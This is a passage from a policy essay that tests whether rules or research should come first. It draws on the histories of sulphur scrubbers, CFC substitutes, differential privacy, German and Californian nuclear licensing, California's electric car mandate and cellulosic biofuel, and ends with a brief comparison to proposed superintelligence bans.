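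This was a failure of compliance feasibility that a test track could not reveal. The trucks met the rule on the day of the test, but the rule's purpose depended on their meeting it every day for years. Catalysts had raised the same worry, but officials could tolerate it largely because a car with a failed catalyst drives as before, whereas a failed brake can kill someone. NHTSA required antilock brakes on heavy trucks again in 1995, after spending several years watching how newer systems held up on trucks in commercial use.

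## Sulphur dioxide, ozone and private data: which came first, the technique or the rule

People who want research to come before rules have their own examples. Gleave cites two, the pollution monitors on American power plants and the statistical method called differential privacy. In many accounts of the ozone layer, governments could ban the chemicals damaging it because industry already had substitutes. These cases are hard to date because it is not obvious when a technique starts to exist. An engineer may show that a device works forty years before a company can buy one that runs reliably.

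### Forty-five years without scrubbers

Sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain, and about two thirds of American emissions have come from power plants. Scrubbers remove it from the smoke. The most common type sprays the smoke with powdered limestone and water, and the sulphur ends up in gypsum, which is used to make plasterboard (CaCO₃ + SO₂ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂).

According to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), a London power station had a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide as early as 1926. American power companies preferred low-sulphur coal or taller chimneys, which spread the gas over a wider area. The federal government began funding research in 1955, yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running on American power plants. A scrubber makes electricity more expensive and earns nothing, so companies had little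 reason to buy one until a law required it.

| Federal rule | What it required | Scrubbers at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | New plants could emit 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in their fuel, which meant removing up to 85 percent, depending on the coal | Three commercial units in the United States |
| 1979 | New plants had to remove 70 to 90 percent, even if they burned low-sulphur coal | In commercial use, but with no long record at the required level on high-sulphur coal |
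| 1990 | Power plants' total emissions had to fall to 8.12 million tonnes a year by 2010, with tradable allowances | The best new units removed 95 percent |

The 1971 rule was a technology-based standard, because the law required the EPA to rely on adequately demonstrated equipment. Power companies sued, arguing that scrubbers had not been adequately demonstrated. Their argument had some merit, because early scrubbers corroded and clogged with mineral deposits that crews had to clear with jackhammers or dynamite, sometimes after only a few days of running.

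The EPA feared that its rule would not survive repeated lawsuits, and it spent heavily to prove that scrubbers worked. In 1972 it paid for three prototypes at a plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Taylor and colleagues consider that test site key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. Public research on sulphur dioxide was important, but spending on it peaked in 1975, after the rule, and rose partly because of the lawsuits.

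Companies challenged the 1979 standard too, because it required more than scrubbers had achieved. A federal appeals court upheld it in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), as Ashford and Caldart recount in *Environmental Law, Policy, and Economics*. The judges held that the EPA could set a limit above what scrubbers had demonstrated over the long term if it had substantial evidence that feasible improvements would let them meet the limit. The standard is therefore somewhere between technology-based and technology-forcing.

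Power companies became better at running scrubbers once they owned some. In the late 1970s a mechanical engineer typically supervised a boiler crew who also looked after the scrubber. By the 1980s companies were hiring chemical engineers or training specialists. At 88 plants, the cost of running scrubbers fell by 17 percent with each doubling of the electricity generated with them. The price of building a scrubber halved over roughly twenty years. A research programme would have missed many of these savings if no company had been running scrubbers every day.

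The 1979 rule applied only to new plants and to major alterations of existing ones, so companies kept their old plants running, and suppliers sold fewer scrubbers than they had expected.

### Trading allowances between two plants

The 1990 law covered the old plants too. The government issued allowances, each of which let a plant emit one ton of sulphur dioxide, and companies could buy and sell them. Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons a year, and the government gives each 5,500 allowances. Plant A can remove up to 9,000 tons with a scrubber for $200 a ton. Plant B has little room for new equipment, so removing a ton costs $600.

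| | Plant A removes | Plant B removes | Combined emissions | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trading | 4,500 tons | 4,500 tons | 11,000 tons | $3.6 million |
| With trading | 9,000 tons | nothing | 11,000 tons | $1.8 million |

With trading, plant A emits 1,000 tons and sells its 4,500 spare allowances to plant B. At $400 each, B pays $1.8 million instead of the $2.7 million it would have spent on removal, and A's sales cover the whole cost of its scrubber.

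Under this system, if plant B's instrument read 10 percent too low, B would need 1,000 fewer allowances and save $400,000 a year. The 1990 law therefore required continuous emissions monitors, which measure what leaves the chimney around the clock. The EPA had already ordered many new plants to install these monitors in 1971, set performance requirements for them in 1975, and used their readings to enforce the 1979 standard.

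Gleave's order, measurement before trading, is therefore right for the 1990 law. But a lack of political will seems to have delayed that law, since the measuring instruments had been in use for years while one acid rain bill after another failed in Congress. President Reagan opposed such a law, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, proposed one. Most companies then complied by burning low-sulphur coal at many plants and fitting scrubbers at a few, which they could have done in the 1980s.

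Trading saves money, but it may not encourage invention. The legal scholar David Driesen argues that trading weakens the incentive to invent at the plants where cutting pollution is expensive. In the example, a device that lowered plant B's cost from $600 to $400 a ton would save B $900,000 a year without trading. With trading, the device would save B nothing, because B can already buy allowances for $400. Trading strengthens plant A's incentive, because cutting its cost by $50 a ton would save it $450,000 with trading and $225,000 without.

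The evidence is mixed on whether emissions trading stimulated innovation. Legal Planet's *Pollution markets haven't stimulated innovation* (2012) describes a later study by Taylor of two American trading programmes, which found that they had not and may have slowed it. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* also finds that scrubber patents peaked before trading began. It finds that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but not much better at removing sulphur, while patents from the 1990s did improve removal. But Taylor and colleagues report that the best new scrubbers already removed 95 percent in 1989, which left limited room for improvement.

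### Counting sulphur patents

Taylor and colleagues also tried to determine whether regulation or public research money did more to prompt invention. They asked the patent examiner responsible for sulphur dioxide controls how he searched for earlier inventions, and used his method to find 2,681 relevant American patents from 1887 to 1997. They also searched patent abstracts by keyword, which gave a more precise set of 1,237 patents granted from 1975 to 1996.

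Until the late 1960s inventors never filed more than four such patents a year, although the government had funded research since 1955. After 1970 they never filed fewer than 76 a year. Filings peaked around the laws and standards of the late 1970s and again in 1992, soon after the 1990 law. They also peaked in 1988, when Congress had not yet passed a new law but people in the industry expected one. Strict rules also changed which methods inventors worked on. Patents for washing sulphur out of coal before burning collapsed after 1979, because that method removed less than 30 percent of the sulphur and could no longer meet the standard for new plants.

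The researchers calculated that, in the larger set, regulation and expected regulation accounted for 39 percent of the rise and fall in patents, and public research spending for 4 percent. In the smaller set, regulation accounted for 64 percent and research spending for almost none.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers represented regulation with a variable that they switched on when inventors were likely to be responding strongly to a government action and off when things returned to normal. That gave them some freedom to fit the patent record, whereas the spending figures were fixed. Patents are also a poor measure of what a government test site achieves, because an entire industry may learn to run scrubbers there without producing a patent. And the EPA's spending in the mid-1970s was a result of regulation, so the effects of spending and regulation are hard to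 separate.

Still, a flaw in the regression would not explain why so few people filed patents while the government paid for research and required almost nothing. Taylor and colleagues warn against an "RD&D and wait" policy, meaning research, development and demonstration with no requirements until the technology matures. They expect such a policy to clean the air very late, or to depend on inventions from countries that did regulate. They recommend combining public research with strict standards.

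### DuPont stops looking for substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs.

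The first restrictions on CFCs were easy to meet because pump sprays were already on sale. Consumer companies began removing CFCs from spray cans in 1975, and the United States banned most such uses from 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. According to Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

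Most experts were pessimistic about going further. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50 percent. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* notes that advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry.

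In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict the remaining uses, but the industry organised against the proposal. The Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, took office in 1981, and new scientific reports made the damage look smaller. Around then, DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Its chemists had found several candidates, but some were toxic and the others cost too much. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive" (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

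In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act. According to NRDC's own account, *Clean Air Warrior*, the group won a settlement that required a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986. DuPont faced the prospect of strict American rules that would not bind its European competitors. In September 1986 it announced support for international limits and resumed work on substitutes, which the industry thought it could develop within five years.

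A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which industrialised countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. They could make part of that cut at once by recycling CFCs and wasting less of them. European countries could also follow the American example on spray cans. One substitute, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production but was unsuitable for many uses. Companies still had to turn chemicals known from the laboratory into products for much of the refrigeration and air-conditioning market.

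### Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the treaty partly to DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and real prices that had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the higher price because a refrigerator needs little of the chemical. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18.

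DuPont lacked only a market, which a law could create. It was in much the same position as California's outside suppliers in 1964. But it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was proposing ten.

Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, gives more credit to the treaty. Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the targets were "initially beyond the reach of best-available technologies". In his view, the treaty assured companies that research into substitutes would be profitable, and the race to develop them began after the signing. He had an obvious interest in crediting his treaty, just as DuPont had an interest in presenting its change of mind as a response to science.

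Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts with patents and scientific articles. She counted the American patents each year that mentioned the 14 chemicals experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared these with patents that mentioned other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. The number of patents on the substitutes was low and flat until 1987, then rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which builds a closer match from the comparison chemicals, gave an increase of about 135 percent.

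European manufacturers had suspected that DuPont supported limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough. Dugoua argues that companies hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable. She found instead that patenting increased gradually, and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Consumer pressure does not explain the increase either, since patents rose about as much for chemicals that shoppers never encountered.

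Her patent count shows when most of the work took place, but not which invention mattered most. DuPont's 1980 process for HFC-134a, the leading replacement, counts as one patent, the same as a minor improvement ten years later. Chemists had also known about this family of molecules since the 1930s. The claim that substitutes were available in 1987 is therefore true only in the sense that companies knew which chemicals to work on. They could not yet have replaced CFCs in most air conditioners.

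The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, called this a "chicken-and-egg situation", because there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people would not accept regulation without the promise of substitutes. The dates suggest a more definite order. DuPont found promising chemicals, stopped working on them when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed when it looked likely. Governments then adopted the treaty based on a forecast, and companies did most of the remaining work under its deadlines. This supports a mild form of the political version of the thesis, since Dugoua thinks the 50 percent target reflected what the industry believed it could achieve with enough research, which is a less demanding standard than a working product.

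### What the expert panels found

The signatories had planned to revise the treaty as they learned more, an approach that Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, calls an adaptive regime. Late in 1988 they set up expert panels, including one to judge how far industry could reduce its use of CFCs and similar chemicals. Most of that panel's members came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers at first excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction.

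The technology panel repeatedly reported that companies could cut faster and further than anyone had thought, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious. Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to the members' incentives. Their employers already faced a 50 percent cut and expected deeper ones, so these companies needed help finding alternatives. Each working group also included people with competing commercial interests who knew enough to challenge one another's claims.

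Governments used these findings when they tightened the rules. UNEP's *Final Report* of a meeting before the 1990 review describes how Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, presented the panels' findings on technical feasibility and proposals for stricter controls. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. According to UNEP, they also asked the panels for the earliest technically feasible dates for further reductions. The United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

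After 1987, officials asked what current technology could achieve before they set limits, much as the feasibility thesis recommends. But the answers they got depended on the rule they had already adopted. In 1979, when no binding cut was in force, experts had estimated the maximum achievable cut at 25 to 50 percent. Ten years later, a panel of users who already had to cut by 50 percent was helping to find ways to cut more.

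Some of the best alternatives to CFCs were not chemicals that DuPont could sell. Electronics companies had used one CFC to clean circuit boards, and DuPont planned to offer them a replacement, but many switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. Other substitutes were also harmful. HCFCs damage ozone, though much less than CFCs, and Congress limited them in 1990. HFC-134a does not damage the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas.

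### The census and its promise of secrecy

The legal duty to protect private data also came before differential privacy. American law required census officials to keep individual answers confidential well before computers existed. Congress suspended some of this protection during the Second World War, when the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. The current statute, from 1954, forbids any publication that would identify a particular person's answers. The bureau can always comply by publishing less. For decades it left out some tables for small areas, and from 1990 it swapped some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere.

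In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who obtains enough accurate statistics from a database can reconstruct most of the records in it. Older methods of protecting the census might therefore be failing without anyone noticing. In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith published the definition of privacy that became differential privacy. They required that one person's presence in a database should make little difference to the probability of any published result:

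P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are any two databases that differ by one person, M is the procedure that turns a database into published statistics, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure has to include some randomness. The privacy parameter is ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by up to about 11 percent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of up to about 2.7.

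A statistician can protect a simple head count by adding a random number whose average size is 1/ε. On average, the published figure is off by about one person at ε = 1 and about ten at ε = 0.1. An error of ten is trivial for a city of 100,000, but a block of 12 residents could be reported as having 2 or 22. Every further statistic about the same people weakens the protection, so an agency has to divide a total "budget" of ε among everything it publishes.

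Census Bureau staff tested whether people could be identified from the bureau's 2010 census results. They reconstructed a record for every person in the country from the published tables alone, then matched these records with commercial data and correctly identified about 17 percent of the population. The bureau decided to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, though it left each state's total population exact.

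Many users of the data objected. The historian Steven Ruggles and his colleague David Van Riper argued that the bureau had overstated the threat, because random guessing would have produced many of its matches. Researchers at Harvard analysed a test version and found that the added noise made it harder to draw voting districts with equal populations and undercounted some racially and politically mixed areas. Alabama sued in 2021, but a panel of federal judges declined to block the method, and the state dropped its case.

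The bureau responded partly by adding less noise. Test files in April 2021 used total ε values of 4.5 and 12.2. The data it published that August for drawing voting districts used 19.61. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee over the whole release is very weak. Defenders replied that the formula describes the worst case, and that a real attacker would learn far less about any one person.

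Differential privacy let Census Bureau officials state how much accuracy they were giving up for privacy. They still had to choose the balance between the two, and critics disputed their choice. The case fits the feasibility thesis badly, because the bureau had a duty of confidentiality for decades before it had a sound way to measure whether it was meeting that duty. The case does support funding basic research, since the bureau could adopt the method for the 2020 census because mathematicians had worked it out by 2006, without any regulator ordering them to.

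### Research money and rules together

Economists use the term induced innovation for the effect of prices and rules on what people invent. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) review this research in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* and find ample evidence that inventors respond to incentives such as higher fuel prices. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and others, examines car-industry patents from 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more electric and hybrid technology and less petrol-engine technology. Companies also tended to stay with the kind of technology they had worked on before.

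Inventors tend to improve whichever technology is already ahead, which is the main reason to subsidise research as well as taxing or limiting pollution. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can produce goods with either clean or dirty inputs. Dirty technology starts ahead, so inventors earn more by improving it, and it gets further ahead. A carbon tax reduces pollution now and makes clean inventions more profitable. Used alone, the tax would have to be very high to redirect research, which would burden the whole economy. A research subsidy redirects inventors more cheaply, so the best policy in the model uses both.

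If clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, the government can eventually withdraw both measures, because clean technology will have taken the lead. Delay makes the later transition longer, because dirty technology improves in the meantime. The model therefore supports funding research, but not waiting for results before acting on pollution. However, it is a theory about taxes and subsidies, and does not test whether officials can set a sensible standard for equipment that nobody has built.

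For ozone, public money went mostly into studying the harm. Dugoua knows of no government programme that paid for research into CFC substitutes. Benedick says public agencies, particularly NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, initially funded most of the atmospheric science, without which governments would have had no reason to act. Companies paid to develop alternatives once they expected to need them. This division of labour makes sense, because a company has little reason to pay for proof that its own product is dangerous. It also weakens the case for treating all safety research as one budget.

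The record for scrubbers and CFCs suggests that rules spur invention better than research money does, but in both cases chemists already knew how to approach the problem. Companies had to make a known process reliable, or a known molecule cheap and safe enough to sell. These cases are much weaker evidence about a rule that requires something nobody knows how to begin.

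## When the required technology did not arrive, 1976 to 2013

Carmakers eventually met most of what Congress demanded in 1970, but some technological requirements go unmet for decades. When a government requires a capability that does not yet exist, it can refuse to permit the activity until somebody develops it, or waive the requirement and let the activity continue. German and Californian law did the first with nuclear power, while American regulators did the second with electric cars and fuel made from straw and wood.

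### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders are designed to make more plutonium fuel than they use. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, and a higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete conditions for such a dangerous technology. It asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was valid, and that court upheld the act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

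The act allows a licence only if the applicant has taken every necessary precaution against damage in light of the "state of science and technology". The judges explained this phrase by comparing it with two weaker ones in German law. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in the gas and water trade magazine energie | wasser-praxis, defines all three.

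| Level | What an operator has to match | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted rules of technology | Methods that practitioners generally accept and that have proved themselves in use, or soon will | Counts |
| State of the art | Advanced methods that leading experts expect to achieve the law's aim | Counts for less in some areas |
| State of science and technology | Whatever leading experts consider necessary, given the latest scientific findings | Irrelevant to averting danger, and secondary to further precaution |

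Suppose a plant depends on a valve that has to close in an emergency. Most operators use one that sticks once in 1,000 attempts, and a few advanced plants use one that sticks once in 10,000. New research then shows that preventing serious damage takes a valve that sticks no more than once in 100,000, and nobody makes one. The "accepted rules" standard would require the common valve, and the "state of the art" standard would require the better one. Under the "state of science and technology" standard, officials would have to refuse the licence.

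The court directly rejected the feasibility thesis. It said that if the necessary precaution is not yet technically possible, the authority may not grant the licence, so what is currently feasible does not limit what is necessary. Roller (2002) quotes the passage in *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums*, a legal opinion for the German environment ministry.

People still misread the Kalkar decision. An article from KAN, a German workplace safety commission, *Standardization and the state of the art*, cites it for the view that the top level means what is "technically feasible at the present time". In 1980, some German lawyers argued that feasible precautions were enough. The wording that Roller quotes rules out both readings, at least for nuclear plants.

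The court also defended the vagueness of the phrase. If parliament had written fixed limits into the act, it would have had to keep amending them, and safety would have fallen behind research in the meantime. The drawback is that officials and judges have to decide what each plant needs.

### Deciding that a safeguard is unnecessary

The court held that officials may license a plant even if they cannot exclude an accident with certainty, provided the probability is as low as possible. The worse the potential damage, the lower that probability must be. BMUV's *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the German environment ministry, reproduces the passage in which the court says that officials must be able to practically rule out the hazard and that everyone has to live with any uncertainty beyond that.

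A third option for officials who face a missing safeguard is therefore to conclude that the plant does not need it. A dispute over a reactor planned at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, shows how this can happen. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg held that the plant needed "burst protection", a structure to contain the steel vessel around the reactor core if the vessel broke apart. A higher court heard evidence and decided that experts could practically exclude such a failure. It still had doubts, because the government's reactor safety commission had recommended burst protection in 1974 for a plant near Ludwigshafen. The Federal Administrative Court replied that the commission had been considering a precaution, beyond what the law required, for a densely populated area.

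Whether or not engineers could have built the structure at Wyhl, the requirement disappeared without anyone building it or waiving the law. That does not mean the judges adjusted the science to suit the available equipment. But a legal test that ignores feasibility gives the same result as one that includes it if those who apply the test find every missing device unnecessary. The Federal Administrative Court tried to limit this risk by holding that officials must consider every scientifically defensible view and may not simply rely on the prevailing opinion among scientists.

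The strict rule was also easier to apply to a new plant than to one already supplying electricity. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, German operators fitted old reactors with equipment such as filters for releasing pressure safely in an emergency. Roller argues that the law required such improvements, as far as they were proportionate, but three state ministries maintained that the operators had made them voluntarily. According to Roller, the improvements did not always make old plants as safe as newer ones.

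Builders had largely finished the Kalkar reactor by 1985, but it never ran. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had turned against breeder reactors, withheld the operating licence, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. Political opposition seems to explain this better than the lack of any particular safeguard. German law now forbids licences for new nuclear power plants, so inventing a missing safeguard would no longer make a plant eligible for one.

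### California and nuclear waste

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and in 1976 no country had a permanent place to put it. That year, California's legislature barred the state's energy commission from approving new nuclear plants until someone had demonstrated a technology for permanently disposing of such waste and the federal government had approved the technology. Another provision, summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), required the commission to check each proposed plant for adequate interim storage of its spent fuel.

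The moratorium is an almost pure conditional prohibition, because any utility could comply by building another kind of power station.

Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety and that California was regulating it while claiming another purpose. The state answered that its concern was economic. It argued that if nobody knew where the waste would go, a plant might cost far more than planned or have to close early, and customers would pay for it. All nine justices agreed in April 1983 that federal law did not displace the moratorium, because the states had always decided which power plants they needed and what those plants could cost. They declined to rule on the storage provision because nobody yet knew how the commission would apply it.

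The justices were deciding a dispute between two levels of government, so the ruling contains no general principle about impossible standards. But it let stand a condition that the utilities could not meet. Paying for research would not have been enough, because the condition also required federal approval.

Approval seemed possible at the time. Congress had just passed a law requiring the federal government to start taking spent fuel from utilities in 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, but Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration stopped it in 2010. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors. California's 1976 moratorium was still in force in 2025.

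How far technology is to blame is debatable. Finland has built a repository in bedrock, and since 1999 the US government has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work in a salt formation in New Mexico. Neither meets California's condition, but both suggest that much of the difficulty is finding a place whose residents and politicians will accept the waste. The moratorium gave utilities a reason to want a repository but no power to make Nevada accept one.

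Several other states copied the idea, and some later repealed or relaxed their versions, including Wisconsin in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017, though the country was no nearer to a repository. A conditional prohibition can therefore end even if the required capability has not arrived. It stays in force by default, but a legislature can remove it at any time if its opponents have a majority.

California's 1976 law exempted plants that companies were already building, including Diablo Canyon. That plant was due to close by 2025, but by 2022 it was producing nearly a tenth of the state's electricity, and officials feared blackouts. The legislature voted to let it run until 2030. This allowed the plant to produce five more years of waste, even though the state still would not permit a new reactor without a solution for the waste.

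### Electric cars by 1998

In January 1990 General Motors showed a prototype electric car, the Impact, in Los Angeles, and in April it announced plans to put the car into production. In September the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, adopted a rule for the seven largest carmakers. Two percent of the cars they delivered for sale in the state from 1998 had to produce no emissions, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. As in 1964, one company's demonstration had made it easier to regulate the whole industry, but this time the company was a carmaker.

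In 1990 carmakers could build an electric car, but they had no battery that would let it compete with a petrol car. An efficient electric car uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per mile, so it needs 20 kilowatt-hours to travel 100 miles, which is only a quarter to a third as far as a petrol car goes on a full tank. Lead-acid batteries of the time stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, so a 20 kilowatt-hour battery would weigh about 570 kilograms. A nickel-metal hydride battery stores roughly twice as much per kilogram and would weigh about 285 kilograms, but nobody made one for cars in 1990.

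The rule was less drastic than the federal law of 1970, which barred a company from selling any model that failed. The penalty was $5,000 for each missing electric car. A company that delivered 200,000 cars a year would need 4,000 of them to be electric in 1998. If it delivered only 1,000 electric cars, it would pay $15 million, or $75 for every car it sold. By 2003 the same company would need 20,000, and if it still delivered only 1,000, it would pay $95 million, or $475 per car. It could also build the required electric cars and sell them at a loss.

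Early in 1991 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler formed a consortium with the federal government to develop better batteries, with a budget of about $260 million. As with scrubbers, public research money came after the rule. Late in 1995 a panel of battery experts told the board that advanced batteries would not be in commercial production before about 2000.

In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road as a demonstration, and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country several years earlier than federal law could have required. The cleaner petrol cars may have made up for much of the pollution that the missing electric cars would have avoided.

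The 10 percent requirement did not last either. The board repeatedly let carmakers meet more of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors and other companies sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002. After changes in 2003, carmakers could comply without selling any battery cars. General Motors had leased out about a thousand EV1s, the production version of the Impact, but took them back and crushed most of them. Battery cars did not reach 10 percent of new sales in California until the early 2020s, about twenty years after the original deadline.

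### Whether the mandate advanced batteries

Supporters of the mandate argue that it worked despite the retreat. It gave carmakers and battery companies a reason to develop nickel-metal hydride car batteries, the type Toyota used in the Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid. Some engineers who had worked on the Impact went on to build an electric sports car that inspired the founders of Tesla. A later version of the rule helped keep Tesla in business by letting it sell surplus credits to carmakers with too few clean cars. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, after selling $68 million of these credits.

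Critics answer that the battery that made electric cars practical came from another industry. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for consumer electronics such as video cameras, and sales of laptops and telephones paid for most of the improvement over the next fifteen years. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on thousands of small cells of the kind found in laptops. On this view, the mandate made carmakers spend heavily on electric vehicles too early, and the batteries would have improved without it.

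The critics are probably right about the battery cell but less so about the rest of the car. Laptop makers had no reason to develop powerful motors, the electronics that control them, or ways to cool thousands of cells in a vehicle. Nobody can know what would have happened without the mandate, or what it might have achieved if the board had held firm. The board had promised to review progress every two years, which gave carmakers regular chances to argue that the batteries were not ready. The EPA had been far less free to postpone the catalyst deadline.

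### Fuel from straw and wood

Producers make most American ethanol by turning the starch in maize into sugar and fermenting it. Straw and wood also contain sugar, in long chains called cellulose, but a tough material called lignin surrounds the chains and keeps enzymes away from them. A producer has to break up the straw or wood with heat or acid, use enzymes to cut the cellulose into sugar, and then ferment the sugar. Scientists had known how to do this for decades, but in 2007 no commercial plant in the United States was doing it.

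That December Congress passed a law that required fuel companies to use cellulosic biofuel in amounts that rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022. The law also required the EPA to estimate each year how much cellulosic fuel producers would make. If the estimate was below the amount in the statute, the agency had to cut the requirement to match, and Congress did not have to vote again.

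| Year | Gallons required by the 2007 law | Requirement after the EPA's cut | Production that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | 6.5 million | none |
| 2011 | 250 million | 6.6 million | none |
| 2012 | 500 million | 10.45 million | about 20,000 |

For 2012 the EPA cut the requirement by 98 percent, but the reduced requirement was still more than 500 times what producers made. The EPA's reduced figures count each fuel as the amount of ethanol with the same energy.

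The EPA's forecasts were poor partly because it got much of its information from the producers, who needed investors and so had reason to sound confident. It first expected one Alabama company, Cello Energy, to supply 70 of the 100 million gallons due in 2010, but Cello supplied none. Regulators usually have to discount pessimism from the firms that must comply with a rule. Here the firms reporting on the technology did not have to comply, and their incentive was to be optimistic.

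Because the cellulosic fuel did not exist, petrol refiners and importers had to comply by buying waiver credits from the EPA. The credits cost $0.78 a gallon in 2012, so meeting that year's reduced requirement cost the industry about $8 million. Meeting the requirement in the statute would have cost $390 million at the same price. The credits also limited how much the mandate could help producers, because refiners would not pay a premium for cellulosic fuel much above the price of a credit.

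The refiners' trade association sued, and in January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, which had reviewed the catalyst deadline forty years earlier, struck down the cellulosic requirement for 2012. The EPA had said it made its forecast with the aim of promoting growth in the cellulosic fuel industry. The court held in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* that the law required a neutral estimate aimed at accuracy, and that the agency could not deliberately lean towards a high number.

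The EPA argued that the law was supposed to force companies to develop new technology. The judges accepted that Congress wanted to encourage the new fuel, but said the pressure fell on the wrong companies. In 1973 a high forecast put pressure on carmakers, who could improve their catalysts, whereas a high forecast for biofuel penalised refiners, who did not make the fuel and could do little to speed up its production. The court compared this to urging producers to do a good job and threatening to fine their customers if they failed.

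The EPA lost because it had misapplied the exception that Congress had attached to the 500-million-gallon requirement. The requirement itself was valid law, and the court did not hold that Congress may require only what is achievable. Afterwards the agency stayed closer to actual production. It first required 6 million gallons for 2013 and later cut that to about 810,000, roughly what producers had made.

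Early in 2007 the US Department of Energy offered up to $385 million towards six cellulosic ethanol plants. Two of them began commercial production in 2014, and both had stopped by the end of 2019. Researchers who studied scrubbers had recommended combining public research money with strict requirements. American biofuel policy did combine them, but the requirement was strict only in the statute. From 2014 the EPA also counted gas from sources such as landfills as cellulosic fuel, which soon made up nearly all of the supply. The agency's cellulosic requirement for 2022 was 630 million gallons, about 4 percent of the 16 billion in the statute.

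### Why officials hold out or give way

| Rule | What happens if officials insist | Substitute | Way out in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| German reactor licensing | Nobody builds a new reactor | Other power stations | Officials can find the precaution unnecessary |
| California's moratorium | Nobody builds a new reactor | Other power stations | None before the condition is met, unless the legislature votes again |
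| Electric car mandate | Carmakers pay fines or sell cars at a loss | Cleaner petrol cars | The board can amend its own rule |
| Cellulosic biofuel mandate | Refiners pay for fuel that does not exist | Petrol and maize ethanol | The EPA must cut the requirement to its forecast |

The clearest difference is whether anyone already depends on the activity. Nobody loses a job or a power supply when a company doesn't build a reactor, although electricity may cost more or come from dirtier plants later. Drivers and refiners already depended on cars and fuel in 1996 and 2012. Diablo Canyon supports this explanation particularly well, because California extended the life of a plant people relied on while withholding permission for new reactors, even though the technology and the unsolved waste problem were the same. For the same reason, the bans on superintelligence that some people now propose would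 be easier to maintain before anyone depends on it.

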